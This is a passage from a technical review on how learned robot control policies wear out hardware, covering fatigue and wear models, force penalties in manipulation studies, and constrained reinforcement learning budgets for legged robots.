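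This is close to a direct case of a policy that obeys a torque limit and breaks the hardware, but it is an engineers' report without counts of broken gears before and after the penalty was added. Haarnoja and colleagues kept the penalty, which covered only the knees, throughout their ablations of the velocity rewards because they considered it necessary for the real robots. They also redesigned the hip joints to spread the load and reduce fatigue breakages. Even so, the robots' performance degraded quickly, mainly because hip joints worked loose or position sensors lost their calibration, and the robots needed regular maintenance.

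### Why wear never shows up in a training episode

A single kick can break a gear, but a part can also fail after many loads that are each too small to break it. This is fatigue, which *Data-driven method for real-time prediction and uncertainty quantification of fatigue failure* (2021) defines as failure under oscillating loads below the material's ultimate strength. A common estimate of the number of cycles a part survives is

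N = a × S^(−b),

where S is the size of the stress cycle, and a and b are constants of the material. If b is 5 (an invented but plausible value), raising the stress by 15 per cent halves the part's life. Miner's rule then adds up the damage from different loads. Each cycle uses up 1/N of the life, and the part should fail when the total reaches 1. Suppose a gear survives a million ordinary steps but only 10,000 hard ones. One hard step in a hundred roughly doubles the rate of damage while barely changing the average torque.

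Sliding parts wear differently. Archard's law, the standard formula, gives the volume of material lost:

volume = K × load × sliding distance / hardness

K is a constant for the pair of surfaces. Friction energy is also proportional to load times sliding distance, so a slipping foot loses material in proportion to the energy it dissipates.

Both kinds of damage are minute over a training episode. In 20 seconds, a leg might complete forty cycles, using up 0.004 per cent of the invented gear's life. *Durability-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization of the Jansen Linkage* (2026) applies Archard's law to a walking mechanism made of rods and pins. The original design loses about 35 mm³ from its joints over a million cycles, so forty cycles would remove about 0.0014 mm³. Changing the lengths of the rods cut the calculated wear by 56 per cent. The mechanism has no learned policy, but the example shows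 that a program can calculate wear for each cycle without waiting for a part to fail.

*BiPathCPG* (2026) measured gearbox life in a bench test, in which a motor swung a 1 kg weight back and forth through two gearbox designs. At peak torques of about 8 N m, both ran for 12 hours, or about 13,000 cycles, with negligible wear. A longer arm raised the peak to 28 N m, and one gearbox stripped a gear after 45 minutes, or about 900 cycles, and the other after 37 minutes. Gravity accounted for only about 11 N m of that peak, and the rest came from reversing the arm's motion. On a robot, the policy largely determines how abrupt such reversals are.

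### Component life as a reward

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, put component life directly into the reward, though for tools that a robot arm holds and not for the robot's gears. The arm pushes a 2 kg object or opens a door with a plastic tool. After each simulated episode, a program calculates the stress throughout the tool, counts the stress cycles and applies Miner's rule to every small element. It then estimates how many more such episodes the most damaged element would survive:

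remaining life = 1/damage − 1

This solves the problem of short episodes by calculating the long-term effect of the current behaviour, as the steady-state temperature does for heat. The policy earns the life reward only if it completes the task, because otherwise it could earn the reward by not using the tool. The program also rescales the reward as it becomes clear during training how long the tool can last.

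For the pushing task, Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained only to do the task, over 100 simulated trials with each of four tools. The estimated tool life was 1.33 to 8.01 times as long, with similar accuracy. They also trained a policy to minimize torque at the end of the arm. It helped with three of the tools, though it fell far short of the life-based policy with one of them, and it did poorly with the fourth, because some of the contact points that needed the least torque put the most stress on a weak part of the tool. This controlled comparison shows directly that low torque can coexist with fast damage, but its tool lives are calculated. Wu and colleagues also cut notches into real tools to speed up failure, used them until they broke, and report that the benefit carried over.

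Work on legged robots has not gone as far. *SATA* (2025) gives a walking policy a "fatigue" signal for each joint and argues that this prevents excessive wear. According to *GPO* (2026), which reuses the signal, it follows

fatigue = 0.95 × (previous fatigue + |torque| × time step)

The signal decays by 5 per cent at every step, so each contribution halves after about 14 steps. It therefore measures recent effort, whereas real fatigue damage does not fade when the leg rests. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) trains policies for a Unitree Go1 with weakened motors, but the simulator lowers the available torque by a chosen factor regardless of how the robot walks. This training can help a robot cope with worn parts but gives it no incentive to reduce wear.

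No study appears to have run two learned gaits on the same kind of robot until parts wore out. At one stride a second, even the hypothetical gear that survives a million ordinary steps would take about 280 hours of walking to fail. A fair comparison would also need several robots for each policy.

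## Stress on hands and arms in learned manipulation

A hand's motors stay loaded for as long as it grips an object, whereas a walking leg's motors rest during each swing. A leg joint that carries a load for half of each stride therefore produces, on average, half the heat of a gripping finger joint that holds the same torque continuously. The gripping motor also runs close to stall, producing torque while barely turning, so nearly all the electrical power it draws becomes heat. Olaf's neck motor overheated in much the same way while holding up a heavy head.

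Ordinary position control makes it easy for a policy to press harder than a task needs. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (Casas, Teal and colleagues, 2026) models the motors of the LEAP Hand, a four-fingered research hand, with the same rule as the A1's PD controller, except that the rule sets current instead of torque. If a cube stops a finger 0.1 radian short of its target and the policy moves the target another 0.1 radian into the cube, the current doubles, although neither the finger nor the cube moves. A reward for the cube's position stays the same, and penalties on joint speed and changes in commands do not increase with the steady push, just as they do not increase when a leg holds a load motionless.

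The parts under load are also small. Some hands have miniature gears in every finger, and others pull their joints with tendons. The thin cables that run to the motors bend with the fingers.

There is much less evidence about these loads than about walking. Researchers have walked loaded quadrupeds under two policies until a motor overheated, and published the temperatures. For hands and arms run by learned policies, most controlled comparisons are of contact force in trials that last seconds, and the reports of worn or broken hands don't include a comparison policy.

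### A penalty that stops a hand from touching anything

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) ran an early controlled study of impact force, *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They chose the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors, partly because its tendons make it prone to wear. The policy earned 1 point when any fingertip pressed a block with more than 5 N of force.

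In simulation, policies trained on that reward alone learned the task quickly but hit the block hard. Limiting motor torque would not have solved this because, as Huang and colleagues argue, the limit has to allow the highest force that a task ever needs, and the robot can then use that force all the time. In the block task, a slow press and a sudden one can both end just above 5 N.

They instead penalized the increase in force, m, from one time step to the next. For each fingertip,

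penalty = −m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2))), with m in newtons.

The penalty is almost zero for small increases in force and about one point per newton for large ones. The figures below come from this formula, with no discounting and on the assumption that 5 N is enough for success.

| How the force reaches 5 N | Total penalty | Total with the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 5 N | −4.99 | −3.99 |
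| Five steps of 1 N | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Ten steps of 0.5 N | −0.24 | +0.76 |
| The finger never touches the block | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy is to press gradually, and at 20 steps a second the gentlest press in the table takes only half a second. But the policies trained with this penalty learned to avoid the block. An untrained hand moves mostly at random and loses points for abrupt touches before it completes a press, so avoiding contact scores better than anything else it has tried. Training quiet gaits for aibo and the G1 posed a similar problem, so their designers raised the penalties gradually.

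Huang and colleagues added a reward for curiosity. In one version, a model predicts the hand's next state, and the policy earns points when the prediction is poor. In the other, the model predicts the impact penalty itself, and the combined reward is

a × surprise + (1 − a) × penalty,

where a is close to 1 for a small penalty and close to 0 for a large one. A light touch therefore earns points as long as the model predicts it badly, while a hard blow keeps nearly its full penalty. This version can still favour too much force if a designer sets a too generously. Tolerating larger penalties makes the task easier to learn but raises the average impact.

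The first experiments studied exploration in simulated hands trained without any task reward. When the hand was rewarded only for curiosity about the next state, the largest impact in each run was typically 5 to 15 N. Adding the impact penalty reduced this to 0 to 5 N with either kind of curiosity, but the hand touched things much less when its curiosity was about the next state, and mostly explored unusual finger positions instead.

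In the pressing task, curiosity about the next state did not get the hand to press the block reliably. A policy with curiosity about the penalty learned as fast as one trained without any penalty and hit the block less hard. The researchers then trained policies directly on a real Shadow Hand, with three runs of 25,000 steps for each reward, and found the same pattern. They also tested a "fragile" block, where an impact above 3 N ended the episode with a loss of half a point. In simulation, policies trained only on the task reward broke this block a few times and then stopped touching it. On the real hand, the policy with curiosity about the penalty learned this task most consistently.

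Huang and colleagues blame the training objective, since policies trained only to maximize reward often learn fast, high-impact motion. Their comparison supports this explanation for impact force, because the policies performed the same task but were trained with different reward terms. However, the policy that hit harder was trained without a force or torque penalty, and the researchers did not measure tendon wear.

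### Force penalties in assembly

Robots that assemble parts cannot simply avoid contact. The clearance around a peg is often much smaller than the error in the robot's estimate of where the hole is, so the robot has to find the hole by touch. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained policies to do this in simulation and ran them on a real Franka Panda arm. Their reward includes the term

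penalty = −β × max(0, contact force − threshold).

Contact below the force threshold incurs no penalty, which should make the robot less likely to learn to avoid contact. The policy takes the threshold and an estimate of the contact force as inputs, so a user can change the permitted force without retraining.

The force also depends on the stiffness of the arm's controller, called its gain. If the target is 2 cm beyond a surface, a gain of 400 N/m produces 8 N and a gain of 600 N/m produces 12 N. Noseworthy and colleagues therefore tested two gains with a policy trained without the penalty. The table gives averages over 45 real trials per row and task.

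| Policy | Peg: success | Peg: average force | Peg: peak force | Gear: success | Gear: average force | Gear: peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty, middle gain | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N |
| Without penalty, middle gain | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N |
| Without penalty, low gain | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N |

Without the penalty, raising the gain by half also raised the average force by about half. The policy evidently set its targets about equally far past the surface in both cases. It received force readings and could have adjusted, but nothing in its reward favoured doing so.

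At the same gain, the penalty roughly halved the average force on the peg but lowered it by only 16 per cent on the gear, where the peak forces with and without the penalty were almost equal. Softening the controller also lowered the force, but the robot succeeded less often than with the penalty. With 45 trials, the difference in success on the peg at the middle gain could be chance, but the 25-point difference on the gear is hard to attribute to chance. In a third task, threading a nut, the nut always slipped out of the gripper under the policy without the penalty.

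It is less clear how strictly the penalized policy obeyed its limit. In a separate test with several controller gains, Noseworthy and colleagues set the threshold at 7.5 N and judged whether the policy obeyed it by the average force in each trial, which stayed low. In the main trials, the force peaked at an average of 12.8 N as the policy inserted the peg, so the policy briefly exceeded the threshold if the same one applied.

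In a more direct test with a plastic buckle, the policy usually stayed within its force threshold, though this was not guaranteed. The buckle needed 15 N to close, and the threshold started at 7.5 N and rose by 5 N after each failed attempt. In nine of ten trials the buckle closed on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. In the other it closed on the second, so the policy apparently exceeded the 12.5 N threshold.

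Noseworthy and colleagues lowered forces to stop parts from slipping or breaking. They do not claim that this extended the life of the arm.

### A learned layer beneath the main policy

A robot can also press too hard because a higher-level program sets a target position too far inside an object. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a "reflex" policy that sits between that program and the joint controller and pulls such targets back. They trained it in simulation against virtual springs, surfaces and rails, with a penalty on force above a threshold. On the robot, the policy receives no force readings and has to infer contact from the last half-second of joint and hand positions.

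Researchers tested the reflex policy by having a two-armed humanoid squeeze and lift a rigid 1 kg box. They deliberately set each palm's target between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box. Under ordinary position control, the joints strained harder as the targets got deeper, and at 17.5 cm the controller became unstable and the arms vibrated strongly. With the reflex policy, the robot lifted the box at every depth.

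In simulation, the reflex policy kept the force at each palm within its threshold of 2 N. The physical robot had no force sensors, so Nguyen and colleagues measured how far its joints were from their targets, which is roughly proportional to torque. These measurements followed the same trend as in simulation, but they do not confirm that the force stayed within 2 N. Latches on the sides of the box also rested on the robot's hands. Without them, two palms pressing at 2 N each would need a friction coefficient of about 2.5 to hold up 1 kg, more than most pairs of materials provide. A robot that lifts a smooth box has to squeeze harder, and its motors have to sustain that effort for as long as it holds the box.

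A second test used a different arm to insert a 12 mm peg into a hole with 0.02 mm of clearance. Each condition had 50 attempts. The forces are estimates from motor current.

| Error in hole position | Control layer | Success | Average force | Highest force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | Reflex | 58% | 7.4 N | 34 N |
| 0 mm | Position control | 22% | 18.9 N | 54 N |
| 2 mm | Reflex | 56% | 7.6 N | 33 N |
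| 2 mm | Position control | 18% | 17.4 N | 74 N |

The comparison doesn't isolate the force penalty, because Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate insertion policy for each control layer. Both policies followed the method of Noseworthy and colleagues with a threshold of 10 N. If both kept that method's force penalty, as the description suggests, the position-control policy was penalized in training for exceeding 10 N but still averaged nearly twice that on the robot. This failure would differ from one caused by leaving force out of training. Training used looser holes, with 1 to 3 mm of clearance, in which a peg is less likely to jam.

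Conventional controllers can also limit force. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated an arm sliding along a flat surface, a conventional controller that regulates force did as well as the reflex policy. Both kept the force at or below about 7.5 N for 95 per cent of the contact time. An engineer has to specify which way the conventional controller should press and how hard, whereas the reflex policy worked without either specification.

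### Burned cables on a gentle hand

*DeXtreme*, by Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), includes unusually frank notes on hardware failure. They trained a policy in simulation to turn a 6.5 cm cube to one target orientation after another with the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motorized joints. The reward penalizes large actions, joint speed and rapid changes in joint targets, but has no term for torque, current or temperature.

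Those penalties are small compared with the 250 points for reaching a target. Moving all 16 joints at 3 rad/s loses 0.43 points per step, or about 13 points a second, so one success offsets the penalty for about 19 seconds of such movement.

Handa and colleagues call their policies "very gentle" because they filter the commands. On the robot, they used the same kind of filter as on the soccer robots, but gave each new command half as much weight. The filter suppresses shaking but not a sustained push, because a constant command still reaches 96 per cent of its full value within a second.

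The hand still needed regular repairs. Ribbon cables to the finger joints broke or burned, which disabled the joints, and smoke once came out of the hand. The researchers replaced cables, tightened screws and rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials. They ran most of their experiments with a worn thumb that had a loose wire connection to one joint.

They attribute the failures mainly to the hand, which they call quite fragile, but add that aggressive movements or heavy use can burn the cables. They used a filter that smoothed commands more strongly on the robot than in training, partly to keep the motor cables from burning, which suggests that the policy's behaviour also mattered.

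Sustained pushing is another possible cause of the burned cables. The researchers noticed that the fingers pushed aggressively at the cube when grippy tape on the palm made it stick, and they removed that tape. Some of their earlier policies also left the cube stuck, and a trial could continue for 80 seconds with the cube stuck. They do not link these episodes to the burned cables and give no current or temperature readings, so the cause remains unknown. They acknowledge that they did not test these observations with rigorous experiments.

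Task performance did little to reveal the damage. The best policy averaged between 21 and 28 targets in a row across three sets of ten trials, and the researchers were surprised that policies did so well with a faulty thumb. They list the thumb as a possible reason for their inconsistent results.

### Loose fingers on the LEAP Hand

Casas and colleagues trained policies for a similar cube-turning task and ran them on a real LEAP Hand. After repeated use, the hand's fingers gradually loosened and the joint at the base of the thumb deformed significantly. The reward covers the cube's position and orientation, success, drops and how far the joints deviate from a reference posture, but it has no term for torque, speed or current.

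Motor data showed that the hand reliably kept to its built-in speed limits, and Casas and colleagues lowered the limit to reduce overshoot. The hand loosened even though its joints stayed within a speed limit. That limit came from the hand's electronics and the researchers' settings, not from a penalty, and it does not restrict how hard a stationary finger presses.

The report by Casas and colleagues is weak evidence against the policy, though. They mention repeated use and a structure that deforms under load, but do not blame the policy. Their remedy was a reinforced base with extra screws for three of the fingers and a new attachment for the thumb. They did not run a gentler policy for the same number of hours, and the fingers might have loosened under any controller. The fatigue calculation that Wu and colleagues used for handheld tools could help separate the policy's effect from these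 other causes, but it would need a model of the stresses in the finger joints.

None of these hand studies reports how hot the motors became. *The MOTIF Hand* (2025) describes a hand with thermal sensors, but the hand uses them to keep its fingers away from hot parts of an object. Reporting motor current would be an easier first step. Casas and colleagues recorded the current in the LEAP Hand's motors, but used it to match the simulator to the hand, not to compare policies.

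## Hardware limits as budgets in constrained reinforcement learning

A policy can still exceed a penalized threshold if it gains enough reward elsewhere. Constrained reinforcement learning instead takes the hardware limits out of the reward and gives each one a budget. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₖ(t)] ≤ dₖ for every constraint k.

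Here r is the reward, cₖ is a cost that the training program calculates at every step, and dₖ is the budget for that cost. A policy that exceeds any budget is not a valid solution, however high its reward. But E is an average over many simulated runs, so each budget limits the expected total cost, not the cost at any one moment.

A discounted total is hard to picture, so designers usually choose a limit D on the average cost per step and convert it with d = D/(1 − γ). If D is 0.025 and γ is 0.99, the budget d is 2.5.

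### Thresholds instead of weights

A designer can't tell from a penalty weight how the trained robot will move. For example, the weight of −0.00000025 on joint acceleration in Wan and colleagues' reward table does not imply any particular acceleration. But a cap of 0.1 m/s on the speed of feet in contact has a clear meaning before training starts. Limits on joint speed and torque are even easier to set, because a program can read them from the robot's description file.

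Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated robot whose reward contained only forward speed and a squared-torque penalty. It bumped its body and shanks, its feet slipped, and it did not trot as they wanted. They added one constraint at a time:

| Constraints in training | Speed reward | Body contact | Speed of feet in contact | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 m/s | 0.50 |
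| Body contact | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.44 m/s | 0.51 |
| Body contact and slip (0.1 m/s cap) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 m/s | 0.50 |
| Body contact, slip and gait | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 m/s | 0.024 |

In the second row, the robot met the limit and stopped bumping its body. Its speed reward rose slightly, but its feet slipped 31 per cent faster. Nothing in training responded to slip at that stage. The size of the increase may be partly due to chance, since the table gives one figure per setting and slip also varied erratically when the researchers used penalties instead of limits.

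Tuning took nine rounds with penalties alone, compared with three with constraints. A slip weight of 100 was too weak, and a weight of 10,000 stopped the slipping but lowered the speed reward to 0.78. The final penalty-only policy earned a speed reward of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the policy trained with constraints. A more experienced or luckier engineer might have needed fewer rounds.

A threshold can be hard to choose even when it has physical units. Kim and colleagues set the slip threshold in their full system after looking at training logs, so it reflects what the policies could achieve rather than how much sliding a foot can withstand.

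### Eleven constraints for a walking robot

The full system has only three reward terms, for following commands, low squared torque and smooth commands. The other requirements are constraints:

| Constraint | What the cost measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position, speed and torque (three constraints) | Share of joints outside their range | 0.025 each |
| Body contact | Whether anything but the feet touches the ground or another body part | 0.025 |
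| Body height and tilt | Whether either is out of range | 0.025 |
| Gait pattern | Share of feet off the planned rhythm | 0.25 |
| Unwanted body motion | Average bouncing, rolling and pitching | 0.35 |
| Contact velocity | Average horizontal speed of feet in contact | 0.2 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Average peak height of a swinging foot | At least 5 or 7 cm |
| Foot height | Average height of the highest foot | At most 9 or 11 cm |
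| Symmetry | Difference between mirrored actions | 0.1 |

The last three thresholds in centimetres or metres per second are those for the four-legged robots.

The constraints from joint position to gait pattern are probabilistic constraints. Their cost is zero when everything is in range and one otherwise, so the average cost is the probability of a violation. The threshold can't sensibly be zero, because a policy chooses its actions partly at random during training and will sometimes go out of range.

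The other constraints, which Kim and colleagues call average constraints, limit the average of a quantity. The researchers chose this type for slip because a foot on slippery ground can't always stay still, so a rule against any movement would be impossible to satisfy.

### How training enforces a budget

Training improves a policy in small steps, so it needs a signal that gets stronger as a budget runs out. Kim and colleagues use interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

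expected reward + Σₖ log(dₖ − Jₖ)/t

Jₖ is the policy's expected total cost, and t, set to 100, controls how sharply the barrier rises near the limit dₖ. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as Jₖ approaches dₖ. Its slope is inversely proportional to the unspent budget, so it is fifty times as steep with 1 per cent of the budget left as with half. The barrier penalty on Olaf's neck responds to the motor's temperature at each moment, whereas this barrier responds to the policy's average behaviour.

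A negative number has no logarithm, so the barrier is undefined for a policy that has overspent, as most untrained policies have. Before each update, the program therefore sets a temporary budget:

temporary budget = max(d, J + 0.02d)

Suppose the original budget d is 2.5 and the current cost is 20. The temporary budget is 20.05, which leaves a margin of 0.05, and the steep barrier pushes the cost down. If the cost falls to 15, the temporary budget tightens to 15.05. This continues until the policy meets the original budget.

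The program also needs a critic to estimate the future cost for each constraint, as it does for reward. Kim and colleagues use a single network with one output per constraint. With ten constraints, it had a tenth as many parameters as ten separate networks and cut the computing time from 0.56 to 0.23 seconds. Its estimates were slightly less accurate, but the policies received similar rewards.

Penalized PPO, or P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replaces the barrier with a simpler term:

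expected reward − κ × max(0, J − d)

The added term is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to the amount by which a policy exceeds it. If κ is large enough, the best policies are the same as those of the original constrained problem. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer algorithm, restates this condition as requiring κ to be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A Lagrange multiplier is the extra reward per unit of budget that the best policy could earn if the budget were slightly larger. If that is 3 points, slightly exceeding the budget adds more reward than the penalty removes at κ = 1, but not at κ = 5.

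Kim and colleagues compared P3O with the barrier method on the Raibo quadruped in simulation. The average contact velocity settled at the 0.2 m/s limit with P3O but fell to 0.15 m/s with the barrier, presumably because the barrier still penalizes contact velocity after the policy has met its budget and P3O does not. The barrier policy also earned more reward and crossed rough ground slightly better, though the rough-ground results overlapped.

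The choice between a barrier and a penalty matters less in theory. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the two can have the same solutions for updates that start within the budget. In both, an update may raise the expected cost by at most a fixed share of the unspent budget. If the share is a tenth, an unspent budget of 1 can shrink to 0.9, then to 0.81. Olaf's neck motor may approach its temperature limit in the same way.

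### Results on seven robots

Kim and colleagues trained policies for seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, six of them four-legged and the other the humanoid Atlas. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque. They also adjusted some constraints for size and build. For example, they loosened the contact-velocity threshold to 0.5 m/s for Atlas, whose feet are boxes instead of spheres.

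In simulation, every policy met every budget. The torque cost was at most 0.004, far below the threshold of 0.025, while the joint-speed cost reached 0.021 on the ANYmal C. The speed of feet in contact averaged 0.10 to 0.15 m/s on the four-legged robots and 0.35 m/s on Atlas. Doubling the reward weight on torque or smoothness for Raibo did not break any budget, whereas changing one weight in an ordinary reward can upset the balance among all the others.

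The researchers also ran policies on the real Raibo and Mini-cheetah. They recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with Raibo and calculated costs of 0.007 for joint position, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque. All three are well below 0.025, which is good evidence that a learned policy met its stated joint limits on hardware. But they report no motor temperatures, impact forces or wear, so it is unclear whether the policy was also gentle on the robot. They checked only what the sensors measured directly, which did not include slip.

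To test how well the constraints carried over to a new robot, Kim and colleagues applied Raibo's training setup to the ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. They also tried a conventional twelve-term reward that they had carefully tuned for Raibo. The policy trained with constraints followed commands about as well as it had on Raibo, whereas the conventional one followed them much less closely and moved its joints far from their normal posture. On Raibo, the conventional policy had followed commands more closely than the constrained one, but that gap nearly disappeared when Kim and colleagues gave both setups the same form of tracking reward.

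The barrier also needs tuning. Raising t from 100 to 1,000 increased unwanted body motion to 0.45, above its threshold of 0.35, and loosening the temporary budgets by ten times as much had a similar effect. With t at 10, the policy stayed well within its budgets but followed commands less closely. Kim and colleagues used one pair of settings for all seven robots, so these problems may be easy to avoid once someone has found good values.

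### Violations on the ANYmal robots

An earlier study, *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization for Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot Locomotion* (Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis, 2020), shows how much more often a policy can exceed its limits on a real robot than in simulation. The researchers trained a policy for the 33 kg ANYmal, with soft limits in the reward and hard limits as constraints. Going too far past a hard limit ended the training episode.

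Strict constrained training made no progress in five billion simulated steps. They therefore subtracted each expected cost with a hand-tuned weight for most of the training and enforced the budgets only in a short final stage. They also had the policy imitate a conventional walking controller. (Kim and colleagues present their P3O test as a comparison with this work, but it seems to compare only the optimization algorithms.)

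The hard limits were 15 rad/s for joint speed and 300 rad/s² for joint acceleration. In five minutes on the real robot, the constrained policy exceeded them 0.0196 and 0.0490 per cent of the time, respectively, about 16 and 28 times as often as in simulation. An unconstrained policy exceeded the limits more than 1 per cent of the time in simulation, though Gangapurwala and colleagues acknowledge that substantially retuning its reward could change its behaviour. The constrained policy's reward also penalized torque and foot slip, but the researchers do not report how much its feet slipped.

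In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared five algorithms on a simulated ANYmal C on flat ground, with the single constraint that no joint should exceed 6 rad/s. They also tested N-P3O, a modified P3O that puts reward and cost on a common scale by normalizing the advantages (estimates of how much more reward or cost an action leads to than expected). With κ = 1, reward and cost then have equal weight whatever units the designer chose.

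| Method | How it handles the limit | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 24.96 | 533 |
| P3O, κ = 1 | Fixed weight on overspending | 25.23 | 62 |
| P3O, κ = 120 | Fixed weight on overspending | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O, κ = 1 | The same, with a common scale | 24.13 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Raises the weight while the policy overspends | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| N-IPO | Logarithmic barrier with a common scale | 24.67 | 1.33 |
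| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 22.28 | 0.96 |
| FOCOPS | Solves for an ideal policy, then fits the network to it | 22.65 | 15.82 |

N-P3O nearly eliminated violations, with a reward only 3 per cent lower than PPO's. But several methods had about one violation per episode, and the differences among these methods were smaller than the variation between episodes. N-P3O's clearer advantage was ease of use, since it worked with κ = 1, while ordinary P3O needed five attempts and a weight of 120. The conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), covers three robot models.

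Enforcing a limit too strictly can make a policy perform its task badly. With some settings, PPO-Lagrangian produced policies with almost no violations but a reward below 2, presumably because the robot barely followed its commands. Lee and colleagues also found that N-P3O could settle on a poor policy early in training if the constraint was strong from the start, so they raised κ gradually.

They then ran an N-P3O policy on a real robot with legs and wheels. They set limits of 6 rad/s and 75 N m, below the physical limits of about 8 rad/s and 100 N m. The baseline was a PPO policy with penalties for exceeding the same limits, which makes this a fairer test than the simulated one.

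On a 20 cm block, the N-P3O policy kept torque within its limit and exceeded the speed limit in two short peaks, while the PPO policy exceeded the limits much more often. The N-P3O policy also slowed the robot before it stepped down, whereas the PPO policy sped up. Lee and colleagues say that slowing down reduced the impact, but they did not measure impact force. If they are right, limiting joint speed and torque also made landings softer, even though impact was not itself constrained.

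### How a policy can meet a budget and still strain the robot

Suppose the average speed of feet in contact is capped at 0.05 m/s. Feet that slide at 1 m/s for 5 per cent of the time and are otherwise still meet this cap exactly, as do feet that creep at 0.05 m/s the whole time. The sliding distance is the same, and if the load is also the same, Archard's law predicts equal wear. But the sudden slides are more likely to make the robot fall, and they cause more wear if they happen when the foot carries more weight, because the cost does not include load. A cap on average squared speed would distinguish the two cases, because that average is twenty times as high for the sudden slides.

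Even a steady average can permit a lot of sliding. If a robot walks 10 km at 1 m/s with each foot on the ground half the time, each foot could slide a total of 1 km under Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 m/s.

A cost that only counts violations ignores their size. Suppose two joints have a torque limit of 20 N m and each exceeds it 2 per cent of the time, one at 21 N m and the other at 40 N m. Both incur the same cost, but if fatigue damage grows with the fifth power of the load, as for the invented gear earlier, each cycle at 40 N m does about 25 times as much damage as one at 21 N m. The motor may not be able to produce 40 N m, but an impact can force that much through the joint, as happened in the soccer robots' knees.

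The count of violations also doesn't measure heat. A joint that holds 19 N m continuously has no violations, but it heats its motor about 11 times as fast as a joint that spends 2 per cent of its time at 40 N m and the rest at zero.

Lee and colleagues tested how the choice of cost affects the size of violations. A cost that only registered whether any joint was too fast led to 0.53 violations per episode, with an average deviation from the limit of 1.02. A cost equal to the square of the excess speed led to 2.77 violations per episode, but the average deviation was 0.64. More frequent but smaller violations may be better for a part that breaks under a single large load. The deviations varied widely, though, so the difference in size is less certain than the difference in number.

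Averaging over joints can hide a problem in one of them. Kim and colleagues' torque cost is the share of joints above their limits. With twelve joints and a threshold of 0.025, one joint may exceed its limit 30 per cent of the time if the others never do. Averaging over terrain can hide even more. If the robot spends a fifth of its time on stairs, one joint could exceed its limit constantly there and the overall cost would be 1/12 × 1/5 = 0.017, still below the threshold. On their real Raibo, the torque cost was only 0.002, so even if one joint caused every violation, it was above its limit just 2.4 per cent of the time. A separate budget for each joint would prevent the problem, and the shared cost network should keep the extra computation small.

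A policy can also meet a budget on total cost by ending the episode early. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.05 per step adds up to 5 over a long walk, twice the budget of 2.5. If the robot falls after 68 steps and the episode ends, the total stays just under 2.5. Kim and colleagues largely avoid this by calculating the average cost per step. *LOCU* (2026), a method for training with several constraints at once, instead keeps a fallen robot in its final state until the episode would have ended.

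Averages suit some quantities well, such as motor heating, which depends on the time-averaged squared torque. A designer could constrain that average for each motor. In the simplified calculation, the Go2's thigh motor could sustain about 5.4 N m, so the cap would be about 29 (N m)². The cap would still need a margin for long climbs, since the average in training includes easier ground.

### Effort as the objective

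Most of these methods maximize task performance and treat hardware limits as constraints. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez and colleagues reversed this for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. They minimized a penalty on effort while requiring a task value equivalent to walking at 0.5 m/s or more. Once the simulated robot exceeded the target speed, training reduced the effort penalty until the speed fell back to the target.

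This arrangement suits a robot that only has to be fast enough. With an ordinary weighted reward, a policy may strain the robot more for a slight gain in tracking, whereas here it gains nothing from performing better than required. The researchers balanced speed against effort with a Lagrange multiplier, and compared a single multiplier with one that varied with the robot's state. The varying multiplier was generally lower, so training put less emphasis on speed.

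*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a simulated walking body. The objective is low effort, and the constraints cover walking speed and a cost called "pain", which includes joint-limit violations and ground reaction force.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

*ECO* (2026) constrains energy use in humanoid walking, but a budget for total energy, like an energy penalty, does not limit the temperature of any one motor. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits jerky motion at every step, with separate constraints for the upper and lower body, and transfers the resulting motions to a real Unitree G1. It warns that constraint settings that work on four-legged robots often make humanoids too cautious or prevent training from converging. This is a reason for caution about Kim and colleagues'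 success with Atlas, which they tested only in simulation.

All these budgets apply during training, but nothing enforces them once the policy runs on the robot. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) uses an optimization method that allows different constraints in training and on the robot. Engineers can therefore adjust the constraints without starting over, though they still have to specify the right quantities.

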